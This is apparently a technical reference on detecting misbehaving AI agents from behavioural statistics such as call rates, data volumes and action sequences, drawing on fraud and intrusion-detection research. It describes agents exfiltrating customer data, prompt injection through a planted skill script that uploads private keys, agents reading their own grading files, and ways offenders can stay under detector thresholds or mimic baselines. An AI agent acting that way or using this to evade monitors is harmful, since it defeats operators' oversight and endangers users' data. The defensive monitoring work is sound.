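# Detecting misbehaving AI agents from behavioural statistics instead of content

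## What behavioural detectors record and how they are scored

Behavioural detection means finding harmful activity from the pattern of what someone does: how often they act, how much data or money they move, in what order, and with whom. Banks use it to find stolen cards, and network administrators use it to find intruders. Researchers have recently begun to try it on AI agents.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, to carry out a task. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them.

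A content check is a filter, a classifier or a second model that reads the text of prompts, reasoning, outputs or tool arguments and judges whether it is harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review other models' tool calls and written reasoning, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring. A behavioural statistic is a number that a detector computes from when, how often, how much, in what order and alongside whom an agent acts, without interpreting the text. It remains unclear whether these statistics can expose harm that content checks miss, and how many false alarms they produce.

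### The event record

Detectors compute such numbers from an event record, a log with one entry per action. A session is all the actions of one agent on one task. The invented record below is from a session in which a user has asked for a summary of October's support tickets. Its first row marks each field as behaviour or content.

| Time | Account | Tool | Size | Result | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
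| *behaviour* | *behaviour* | *behaviour, partly content* | *behaviour* | *behaviour* | *content* |
| 09:14:02 | A-207 | database query | 0.4 MB | success | tickets opened in October |
| 09:14:09 | A-207 | file read | 0.1 MB | success | report template |
| 09:14:31 | A-207 | database query | 212 MB | success | all customer records |
| 09:15:10 | A-207 | shell | 61 MB | success | compress the customer export |
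| 09:15:22 | A-207 | web request | 61 MB | success | post the archive to a file-sharing site |
| 09:15:40 | A-207 | file write | 0.1 MB | success | ticket summary |

Without the last column, a detector can still tell that the agent took six actions in 98 seconds, that its second query returned 530 times as much data as its first, and that a large query, a shell command and a large web request followed one another within a minute. If it had other accounts' records, it could also check whether they sent data to the same place that morning. In this session, the last column is stronger evidence of misbehaviour than any of these numbers, so a content check that read it would do better. Behavioural statistics are useful because in other sessions that column can be missing, uninformative or false.

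Real records have much the same fields. OpenTelemetry, an open project that writes common formats for software logs, covers agents in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which is still in development. The conventions require the names of the operation and the model's provider, call for a conversation identifier where one exists and an error class where something failed, and recommend counts of input and output tokens (word fragments). System instructions and chat history are "Opt-In", so a log that follows the conventions records behaviour by default and includes the text only if somebody switches it on.

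The border between behaviour and content is blurred. A tool name like "web request" reveals little, but "delete customer" reveals most of what happened, and a file path or host name can reveal even more. A name is behaviour if the detector only counts it, notes its place in a sequence or checks whether it has occurred before, and content if the detector relies on its meaning. One way to test this is to replace every name with a random code, always using the same code for the same name, which leaves a behavioural statistic unchanged. A tool's broad class (reading, writing, running a program or sending data out) also counts as behaviour, since nobody has to interpret an agent's text to know it.

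### Three kinds of misbehaving agent

An agent can do harm by following a malicious user's instructions. The user's account may have no history of honest use, so a detector has to compare it with other accounts. The user can also study the detector, change tactics and open new accounts.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an honest user's agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working. The account's own history is useful for detecting this, because the agent's behaviour may change abruptly when it reads the planted text.

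An agent may also pursue its assigned goal by unauthorised means when nobody has attacked or misused it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data it already held to a public paste service just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Most of such a session is ordinary work on the task, and the harmful part may be one small action among hundreds.

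NIST similarly distinguishes attacks through adversarial data from uncompromised models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. Its request excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks and refers to separate guidance on misuse. It also lists models with a planted backdoor. Backdoored models would probably look like hijacked agents to a detector, since in both cases a third party's instructions replace the user's.

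### What a content check can miss

A series of steps can cause harm even when each step is acceptable. Analysts query customer tables, compress files and post archives to outside hosts as part of their work, so a check that examines one action at a time may pass all three, even if together they leak customer data. A check that examines the whole session could detect the combination, but not if a user spreads the steps over several sessions or accounts and no single check covers them all.

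The text may also be unavailable. Operators may not have recorded it, for privacy or storage reasons, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave it out by default because the fields for it are opt-in. Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return an agent's reasoning in encrypted form, so a customer can see the agent's actions but not its stated reasons for them. The provider can presumably still read the reasoning, so how much this matters depends on who is monitoring the agent.

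Finally, the text may be available but reveal little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it does write. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models scale. Text can also mislead a language model that reviews a session, because the reviewer reads whatever an attacker has put into the tool outputs and may accept it as true.

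Behavioural statistics may not reveal misbehaviour, however they are recorded and scored. An agent can leak a password in one short message, and the session's counts, sizes and timings may look like those of any other.

### Anomaly detectors and signature rules

Most later work on behavioural detection in computing descends from a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the exploit. Her records had six fields: who acted, the action, its object, any resulting error, the resources used, and the time. These fields, except the object, make up the behavioural part of the table above.

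From these records Denning's model builds a profile of each user's normal activity, which is to say a baseline: a description of normal behaviour with which a detector compares new behaviour. The quantities in a profile are counts of events in a period, the time between events, and amounts of some resource. The simplest test is a fixed limit. More than ten or so failed passwords in a short time suggests a break-in, whoever the user is. A slightly better test learns the limit from the user's own past. If a quantity *x* has had mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the detector raises an alarm when

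|*x* − *μ*| > *dσ*

for some chosen *d*. The value at which the alarm goes off is the threshold. Denning pointed out that this needs no assumption about the shape of the data, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/*d*² of observations can fall outside the band. At *d* = 4 that is 6.25%, though for most real quantities the true share is much lower. Suppose account A-207 had previously sent out 2 MB a session on average, with a standard deviation of 3 MB. Its 61 MB upload is then almost 20 standard deviations above the mean.

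A behavioural detector is an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a baseline. A signature rule instead raises an alarm when activity matches a known bad pattern, such as a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unfamiliar host. Denning left rules about known security flaws out of her model because, she argued, they would have made it much more complicated and could not have caught anyone who exploited a flaw nobody had suspected.

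Signature rules have the advantage that each alarm comes with an explanation. An anomaly detector can only report that something is unusual, and the cause may be harmless, such as a new project or a change of software. It can also miss harm, because an offender may use the system normally, contrary to Denning's hypothesis. How often this happens has to be measured, and the rate probably differs between an intruder in 1987 who has guessed a password and an agent that has permission to do nearly everything its user can do.

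### Who writes the record

Denning could assume that the operating system, not the intruder, kept the log. This assumption often fails for agents because the software that runs the agent usually writes the log too. Bühler and colleagues object that such a log records nothing smaller than a single action, so whatever happens inside that action is lost. They also object that the log contains what the agent reports about itself, so it is evidence only if the agent cooperates.

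In one example, an agent checks a bibliography using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts. An attacker has added a line to the instructions that tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the requested check. The agent's log shows one command, which finished successfully. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. Here, they show the upload program opening a private key and then connecting to the attacker's server.

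The gap between the agent's log and the system calls matters even when nobody is hiding anything. In an honest run of the same task, one snippet of code appeared in the log as a single action, while the system calls showed 35 connections to a publications database to look up seven titles. The rate a detector computes can therefore differ by a factor of 35 depending on which record it uses.

AgentSpy deals with this by running the agent in an isolated virtual machine and recording the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also argues for recording in the operating system's kernel, because scripts that an agent generates, and child processes without their own logging, may leave no trace in the application's log. *AgentSight* (2025) cautions that tools that record only system calls lack the context to tell a benign task from a malicious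 one. Some agents also call tools that run on a provider's servers, where monitoring on the user's machine cannot record what they do. The provider's own request logs could record this activity instead, as long as the agent cannot edit them.

A record like this may carry enough information to distinguish very different tasks. AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each, and measures how far the proportions in two runs overlap. This is a behavioural statistic because the names serve only as labels. The researchers ran 77 tasks three times each with three different models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of one task were more alike than a set with runs of another task mixed in. The test was easy because, for each task, the researchers took the other runs from the task with the most dissimilar instructions. Detecting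 misbehaviour could be harder, since a harmful session may differ from a harmless one by a single upload.

They also manually inspected the 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs passed every test of the result. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, and in six, all with the same model, the agent read the files used to grade it. The commands, files and hosts in the record helped people find these cases, but no detector found them automatically.

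### Scoring a detector

The second part of AgentSpy is a set of signature rules. They raise an alarm when, for example, a program reads credentials, deletes files outside the agent's workspace or contacts a host that is not on the task's list. The rules combine behaviour and content, because writing them requires knowing which folders hold keys. Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks, each hidden in a script. They ran each task five times with the instruction to run the script and five times without it, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 50 runs. The usual measures of performance can be calculated from the counts in this test.

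| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful runs | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Harmless runs | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

- The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 14 of 18, or 78%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 0 of 32.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful: 18 of 50, or 36%.
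- **Precision** is the share of alarms that point to harmful cases: 14 of 14, or 100%.

Zero false alarms in 32 runs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. The detection rate is an average over the attacks the testers chose. The rules caught all 14 runs in which the agent destroyed data, stole it, disrupted the service or installed malware, but none of the four in which it set up a backdoor. The backdoor attack only added a malicious address to the settings of a code repository inside the workspace, and crossed no boundary that the rules covered. With a different mix of attacks, the same rules could have scored anything from 0 to 100%. Precision depends on the base rate. It falls as harmful cases get rarer, even if the detector does not change, and no real service has a base rate anywhere near the 36% in this test.

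These four measures describe a detector at one threshold. Many detectors give each case a score and let the operator choose the threshold. For these, researchers often report the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores sessions by how much data they upload. Three harmful sessions uploaded 9, 40 and 300 MB, and four harmless ones uploaded 2, 5, 12 and 20 MB. The harmful session has the larger upload in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 25 MB would catch two of the three harmful sessions with no false alarms. Catching the third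 would require a threshold just below 9 MB, which would also flag half of the harmless sessions.

AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it includes performance at thresholds that no operator could use. If every harmful session scores higher than 95% of the harmless ones but lower than the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 5%. The detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is usually more informative.

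A detector's error rates also depend on whether it scores single actions, whole sessions or accounts. If one harmless action in 1,000 raises a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless sessions with 200 actions will raise at least one false alarm.

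## Detecting unusual rates and volumes

The simplest behavioural statistics are rates and volumes, such as calls per hour, failed logins per day or megabytes sent out in a session. To use one, a detector needs a standard for what counts as excessive. It can apply the same limit to every account, or compare each account with its own past or with similar accounts. It also needs a rule for how long to keep counting, because an excess that is unremarkable in one hour may be suspicious if it continues for ten.

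### Fixed limits and velocity rules

Port scanners try to connect to many addresses at a site to find vulnerable machines. Network administrators used fixed limits against them, with the same limits for every source. The Network Security Monitor, an early intrusion detector, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a set time. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) point out in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that a scanner who knows the time window can avoid detection by scanning more slowly, and that web crawlers exceed the limit while doing legitimate work.

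Payment companies call their limits velocity rules. A typical rule caps the number of purchases on a card in ten minutes, or the total spent in a day. Other rules count how many different cards one device or internet address has used, since thieves often test a list of stolen numbers with small purchases. Some rules check how fast a cardholder would have had to travel between purchases. If a card is used in two shops 1,000 km apart within half an hour, at least one of the buyers is probably a thief.

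Phone companies detected cloned mobile phones by looking for calls that one customer could not have made. Thieves cloned a phone by intercepting the identifying numbers it broadcast and programming them into another phone, and the network then billed the first phone's owner for both. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, tested a detector that looked for overlapping calls on one account and for consecutive calls too far apart for one traveller. Its alarms were nearly always right, but it missed most of the fraud. It classified 82% of days correctly in a test where 80% were honest, so it caught only about a tenth of the fraudulent days. These checks work only when the customer and the thief make calls close together in time, and many customers rarely used their phones.

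Limits on counts and amounts are easy to apply to agents, and most online services already have them. The travel rule is harder to apply because one agent account can legitimately run many sessions at once from several data centres.

### Comparing an account with its own past

Denning's model learns its limit, |*x* − *μ*| > *dσ*, from each user's history, so the limit adapts to differences between users. Fawcett and Provost give the example of a customer who averages five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. For that customer, fifteen minutes is five standard deviations above the mean, but it would be normal for somebody who spends most evenings on the phone there.

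Pooling all customers' calls can completely hide evidence of fraud in individual accounts. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each cloned phone in the other city. The city where a call is made doesn't help identify fraud across all calls, but it is excellent evidence within any single account.

Fawcett and Provost therefore searched each account for rules that distinguished fraudulent calls from honest ones, and kept 99 that recurred across accounts. From these they built monitors that compared each account's day with its own first 30 days, which were free of fraud. The final detector combined 11 monitors in a weighted sum. They ran ten tests, each on 5,000 account-days from a different set of New York area accounts, and scored each detector by the cost of its errors, at $5 for a false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of missed fraud.

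| Detector | Best accuracy | Lowest cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Rules from pooled calls, two versions | 88% | $8,611 and $8,686 |
| Total usage, compared with own past | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built detectors combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| Eleven learned monitors combined | 92% | $5,403 |

The fourth row, total usage, may be the most useful for agents. It is a single number that requires no knowledge of how thieves behave, and it achieved 88% of the savings of the best system in the table. The rules from pooled calls did worse than total usage, even though Fawcett and Provost also compared the rules' output with each account's own past.

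The test was easier for these detectors than real use would be. A fifth of the days were fraudulent, far more than a phone company would see. Fawcett and Provost also discarded days with only one to four minutes of fraud because many of those labels were probably wrong, but fraud is hardest to detect from volume on such days. They add that the usage detector's false alarms fall on the heaviest users, who are the best customers, so $5 may be too low a cost for a false alarm.

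It is unclear how well this carries over to agents. Phone customers have habits, but an agent may write a short report on Monday and migrate a database on Tuesday. The standard deviation of its account's history would then be so large that little new activity would look unusual.

### Comparing an account with its peers

A peer-relative limit replaces the account's own mean and standard deviation with those of a group of similar accounts. For account *i* in group *g*, the detector raises an alarm when

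(*x*ᵢ − *m*₉) / *s*₉ > *d*

where *m*₉ is the group's typical value, preferably the median so that a few extreme accounts cannot move it, and *s*₉ is the spread within the group. The comparison works for a new account with no history. It also copes with changes that affect everybody. If a new model version makes twice as many tool calls as the old one, every agent departs from its own past on the same day, but none departs from its peers. The weakness is that an attack on the whole group at once would look normal.

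The results depend heavily on which agents are grouped together. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in its guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections, because an agent that looks up documents and one that writes code have very different normal patterns. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif (2026) proposes comparing each agent both with its own baseline and with a group that shares its purpose, deployment, framework or role.

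*Detecting Fraud in the Real World* describes a method that Cahill, Lambert and colleagues developed at the telephone-equipment maker Lucent. It first compares a new account with other customers, then shifts to comparing it with its own past calls as the account ages. Each customer has a signature, a small set of histograms that estimate how likely the customer is to make calls of each length, at each time of day and so on. A new account is given histograms from honest customers whose first calls were similar. The method can therefore catch people who open an account with no intention of paying. Every call on such an account is fraudulent, so it never has the 30 clean days that Fawcett and Provost use.

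After each call, the signature moves slightly towards what the customer has just done:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *w*)*A*ₙ + *wX*ₙ₊₁

Here *A*ₙ is the histogram after *n* calls, and *X*ₙ₊₁ has a 1 in the bin for the new call and 0 in every other bin. With *w* = 0.05, a call made ten calls ago has about 60% of the weight of the latest one, and after 45 calls the borrowed histogram has only a tenth of its original weight.

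The system scores a new call *x* as log(*F*(*x*)/*A*(*x*)), where *F* is a similar histogram built from known fraud. If 1% of a customer's calls last over an hour and 10% of fraudulent calls do, such a call scores log 10, or 2.3. A call that is rare for the customer but equally rare in known fraud scores zero. Calls with high scores do not update the signature, so fraud does not become part of the customer's normal behaviour. One call is rarely enough for an alarm, so the system averages recent high scores.

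Cahill and colleagues designed this partly to avoid maintaining ordinary limits. Limits that vary by time of day, type of account and type of call can number in the thousands, and an expert has to review them as traffic changes. A score on a single scale needs only a few thresholds. The signatures were also small, taking up 300 MB for about 1.5 million wireless customers, compared with 33 GB for their call records. However, Cahill and colleagues report no detection rates or false-positive rates, so the case for signatures is based on their design. An agent provider could keep the same kind of histogram for tool classes, data sizes and results, though it would probably have few confirmed harmful sessions to build *F* from.

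### Adding up small excesses

A limit on calls per hour is poor at detecting a small, sustained rise. Suppose an agent's average goes from 40 calls an hour to 46, perhaps because someone has given it a side job. If calls arrive independently at a steady average rate of 40, the hourly count has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. A count of 46 is less than one standard deviation above the mean, and an agent still averaging 40 would make 46 or more calls in about one hour out of five.

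The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such excesses. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, trace it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. At each step *t* the detector computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. Here *x*ₜ is the new count, *μ* is the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance that makes the sum drift downwards while behaviour is normal. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not build up credit that an offender could spend later.

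With *μ* = 40, *k* = 3 and *h* = 30, each hour adds the count minus 43. An invented run after the rise might look like this:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 44 | 51 | 47 | 39 | 50 | 48 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| *S*ₜ | 1 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 25 | 28 | 36 |

The alarm comes in the tenth hour, although no hour was even two standard deviations above normal.

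The allowance of 3 is half of the rise from 40 to 46. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a CUSUM chart with this allowance detects a rise of that size sooner, on average, than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate, because it adds up evidence for the higher rate. For normally distributed counts, the logarithm of how much likelier a count *x* is at a mean of 46 than at a mean of 40 equals (6/*σ*²)(*x* − 43). The detector adds up *x* − 43, which is proportional to this logarithm. When the sum reaches *h* = 30, recent counts are about 90 times likelier under the higher rate than under the lower one.

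The average time to an alarm has a good approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives it as

ARL = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

where ARL is the average run length, meaning the average number of steps before an alarm. *b* is *h*/*σ* + 1.166, and Δ is (true mean − *μ* − *k*)/*σ*. In this example *b* is 5.91.

- **After the rise to 46**, Δ = 3/6.32 = 0.474 and the ARL is 10.2 hours.
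- **At the normal 40**, Δ = −0.474 and the ARL is 590 hours, so an honest agent causes a false alarm about once in 25 days.

In one simulation with normal data, Chen and colleagues found an average run of 7.31 steps, compared with 7.34 from the formula. Hourly counts are slightly skewed, so the real false-alarm rate is probably a little higher than the formula implies. For comparison, an hourly limit with the same false-alarm rate would be between 58 and 59 calls, and would take about 42 hours to detect the rise.

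One false alarm per agent every 25 days becomes a problem when the operator has many agents. With 10,000 agents, all behaving normally, the detector raises about 400 false alarms a day. Raising *h* from 30 to 48 reduces this to about 27 a day but increases the average time to detect a real rise from 10 hours to 16. The longer delay is worth accepting because it grows in proportion to *h*, while the false-alarm rate falls roughly exponentially.

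The calculation is much more sensitive to *σ*. Real agents probably work in bursts, making hundreds of calls for one task and then none. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, an honest agent would cause a false alarm every 24 hours instead of every 590, and 10,000 agents would cause about 420 an hour. To get back to one false alarm every 590 hours, the operator would have to raise *h* to about 99, and detection would then take 29 hours. The formula also assumes that successive hours are independent, which is false for an agent in the middle of a long job. An operator should set *h* from recorded traffic rather than the formula.

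CUSUM suits misuse that goes on for hours or days. The hypothetical agent in the previous section exported the customer records and finished its task in 98 seconds, so a CUSUM of hourly call counts would have missed it. An offender who knows *k* and *h* can also keep the excess small enough to avoid an alarm, and the section "Offenders who adapt to the thresholds" shows how much misuse this allows.

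### Testing after every action

CUSUM can raise an alarm, but it never clears anybody. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can do both. After each observation, the detector updates the likelihood ratio

Λₙ = ∏ P(*y*ᵢ | harmful) / P(*y*ᵢ | harmless)

which is the probability of everything observed so far if the source is harmful, divided by its probability if the source is harmless. The operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate *α* and a desired detection rate *β*. The test raises an alarm when Λₙ reaches *β*/*α*, clears the source when Λₙ falls to (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*), and otherwise waits for more data.

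These thresholds limit false positives because a harmful source is at least *β*/*α* times as likely as a harmless one to produce any given sequence of observations that ends in an alarm. Adding up all such sequences shows that the true detection rate is at least *β*/*α* times the true false-positive rate. Since no detection rate can exceed 1, the false-positive rate cannot exceed *α*/*β*, which is 1.01% when *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.99. The guarantee holds only if the two probability models are right and the observations are independent.

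Jung and colleagues used this test on port scanners. In day-long connection logs from two research laboratories, the share of a visitor's attempts that failed separated scanners from other visitors much better than the number of unresponsive addresses the visitor had tried. They used that count first, but it did not work because some scanners were fast and others very slow. For most visitors, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Known attackers nearly always failed, because they did not know which machines existed.

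The test therefore uses only whether a visitor's first connection to each new address succeeds. Jung and colleagues assumed that harmless visitors succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%, so each failure multiplies Λ by four and each success divides it by four. The test raises an alarm when Λ reaches 99, which takes four more failures than successes (Λ = 256), and clears the visitor when Λ falls to 1/99, which takes four more successes than failures. It does not use timing, so slowing down does not help a scanner evade it.

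They compared the test with two existing detectors, among visitors who tried at least four addresses. Bro, as the laboratories had configured it, flagged a source after 20 addresses and counted only failures for the most common services. Snort flagged a source that tried five addresses within 60 seconds. At the larger laboratory the results were:

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | Average addresses tried before alarm |
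| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential test | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

The detection rates in this table are less impressive than they look. Of the 813 scanners at that laboratory, Bro had identified 121. Jung and colleagues had labelled the other 692 themselves, because more than 80% of the addresses those scanners tried had failed. They call their own argument "nearly circular", and it is, because the test detects the same property that they used to label most of the scanners. The results for worms are better evidence, because Bro had recognised the worms by what they sent. The sequential test caught 27 of 32 worms at one site and 45 of 51 at the other, and missed the rest because they had tried too few addresses. It also caught every scanner that Bro had flagged, after about four addresses instead of 21 or more, and this gain in speed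 does not depend on the labels that Jung and colleagues added.

The false alarms matter for agents too, because most of them came from harmless automation. At the larger laboratory, the test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors, and 29 of the 33 were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on other people's traffic.

In Jung and colleagues' simulation, a decision was final, so a visitor who began with four successful connections could then scan freely for the rest of the day. A monitor for long-running agents would have to start a new test whenever it cleared an agent, which is roughly what CUSUM does when its sum returns to zero.

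Other researchers extended the method. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) applied Wald's test to how fast a machine contacts new addresses, instead of how often its connection attempts fail (*On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*). Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) reconsidered scan detection for networks where machines and services come and go, and where a legitimate visitor may also fail to connect because its information is out of date (*Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*).

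### Which quantities suit agents

Speed used to be good evidence of automation, and automation was often suspicious. Sharif puts agents' event rates at ten to a thousand times those of human users. Anthropic described a 2025 espionage campaign in which agents made several requests a second. No human hacker could work that fast, but the rate would not distinguish those agents from busy legitimate ones. A limit set for humans would flag nearly every agent, though a high call rate may still reveal a stolen key or a runaway loop if the detector compares it with the right baseline.

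The phone and port-scan studies suggest measuring quantities that depend less on how much work an agent does. The candidates below all come from the behavioural part of the event record.

| Quantity | Harm it might reveal | Harmless cause | Support for use on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls per hour | stolen credentials, hidden second job | larger task | AWS recommends it |
| Share of calls that fail | probing for files, hosts or permissions | broken tool, failing software tests | AWS recommends error rates |
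| Repeated attempts at one action | guessing passwords, working around a block | unreliable network | by analogy only |
| Data accessed or sent out | theft of data | backup, large report | AWS recommends data access volume, and outbound email for support agents |
| Data read relative to text produced | bulk collection | summarising long documents | by analogy only |

None of this support comes from experiments. AWS recommends learning a baseline for each agent and choosing measurements that fit its job, such as commands executed for a coding agent or query volume for a data-analysis agent. It reports no detection or false-positive rates, and it recommends its own products. Sharif's draft only specifies a format and a protocol. AgentSpy did test agents, but its alarms came from rules about files, hosts and credentials, and it used counts to compare tasks. There seems to be no published test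 of how well any of these quantities alone separates harmful agent sessions from harmless ones.

Failure rates look promising because an intruder's agent, like a port scanner, often has to guess what exists and what it is allowed to access. But the gap in failure rates between harmful and harmless agents is probably smaller than it was for scanners. With Jung and colleagues' settings, the formula for Wald's test gives an average of 5.4 attempts to detect a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time. If harmful agents succeeded in 60% of their calls and harmless ones in 80%, the same formula would give about 43 calls. Coding agents also fail constantly in harmless work, since they run tests to find out what is broken. Counting only refusals, such as denied permissions and rejected logins, would probably work better, and the result field can record these without anybody reading the text.

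The volume of data an agent sends out is more directly tied to harm. An agent that steals a database has to move it somewhere, and compressing the data or sending it slowly can hide only part of the transfer. Measuring volume does not help detect the theft of small secrets such as passwords.

Like the share of failed connections, the ratio of data read to text produced is appealing because it need not grow with the size of the job. The token counts that OpenTelemetry recommends would supply part of it. However, an honest agent that condenses a thousand pages into one also has an extreme ratio, so agents would have to be compared with others doing the same kind of task. It also matters where the output goes. An agent that reads 200 MB and writes a page to its user is probably summarising, while one that reads 200 MB and sends 60 MB to an outside host is more likely to be copying.

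## Detecting unusual sequences of actions

Two sessions can contain the same actions and differ only in their order. An agent preparing a sales report might fetch exchange rates from the web, query the sales database and then write the report. Another might query the database first, then make a web request and write the report. Their tool-call counts are identical, but only the second agent had sales data it could leak when it made its web request. A detector that uses order can tell the two sessions apart. How well it works depends on how regular the order of normal actions is, which varies a lot between programs, people and agents.

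### Learning short windows from normal runs

The best-known method comes from *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996). They monitored the system calls of programs that run with full administrator rights, such as the mail program sendmail, because an attacker who takes over such a program gains the same rights. A complex program rarely produces the same complete list of calls twice, but the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent, probably because the program's code is fixed. Forrest and colleagues expected a break-in to disturb this order by triggering unusual error handling, running the attacker's own code or starting a new program.

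The detector first slides a short window along the calls from normal runs. For each call, it records which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to the end of the window. It then slides the same window along a new run and counts the pairs of calls that it never recorded at that distance. It doesn't use the calls' timing or arguments.

In their example, a normal run consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. A new run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs of calls that are up to three places apart. The change creates four pairs that the detector has never recorded, so the mismatch rate is 4 of 18, or 22%.

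Two years later, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) described a detector that stored whole windows instead of pairs. A run of *n* actions contains *n* − *k* + 1 overlapping windows of length *k*, and the detector counts how many are missing from its database. This is stricter, since a window can be new even if every pair in it has been seen before. The example below uses whole windows because they are also easier to follow by hand.

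### The window method applied to an agent

Suppose an agent has five tools: database query, file read, shell, web request and file write. Its baseline comes from three harmless sessions, and the windows are three actions long.

| Task | Tools in order | Windows added to the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales report | web, query, read, query, shell, write | web–query–read, query–read–query, read–query–shell, query–shell–write |
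| Ticket summary | query, read, query, write | read–query–write |
| Script repair | read, write, shell, write | read–write–shell, write–shell–write |

Five tools allow 125 different windows of length three, and the baseline contains seven of them. If it contained most of the 125, hardly anything could look unusual. Now suppose the agent steals customer data in two different ways:

| Harmful session | Tools in order | Windows not in the baseline |
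| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload by web request | query, read, query, shell, web, write | 2 of 4: query–shell–web, shell–web–write |
| Upload by script | web, query, read, query, shell, write | 0 of 4 |

In the first session, shown in the event record near the start of this reference, account A-207 exported the customer records. The session has exactly as many calls to each tool as the harmless sales report, so counting tool calls can't distinguish them. The window method catches it because the agent had never before made a web request straight after a query and a shell command.

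In the second session, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions, queries all the customer records and runs a script that uploads them. Because the upload happens inside the shell command, the sequence of tools is the same as for the sales report. Only the arguments differ, so the method misses the upload. A limit on outgoing data might still catch it if the operator records network traffic. An attacker who knows the baseline can deliberately choose a sequence that matches it, which the section "Offenders who adapt to the thresholds" discusses.

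The method can also flag harmless sessions. The first time a user asks the agent to query some figures, draw a chart and post it to the company's website, the session contains the sequence query–shell–web and sets off the same alarm as the theft.

Hofmeyr and colleagues reduced such false alarms by counting the positions in which a new window differs from the most similar window in the baseline (the Hamming distance). Query–shell–web differs from query–shell–write in one position of three, while shell–web–write differs from every stored window in at least two. A run's score is the largest distance among its windows divided by the window length, here 2/3. Unlike a count of mismatches, this score does not automatically grow with the length of the run.

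### Error rates on system calls

Forrest and colleagues built their sendmail baseline from 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs of calls within six-call windows. In other programs, 5% to 32% of pairs were absent from this baseline. During successful attacks on sendmail, only 0.3% to 4.2% were absent, because most of what sendmail does during an attack is ordinary. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold for flagging an attack, so the experiment gives no detection or false-positive rate.

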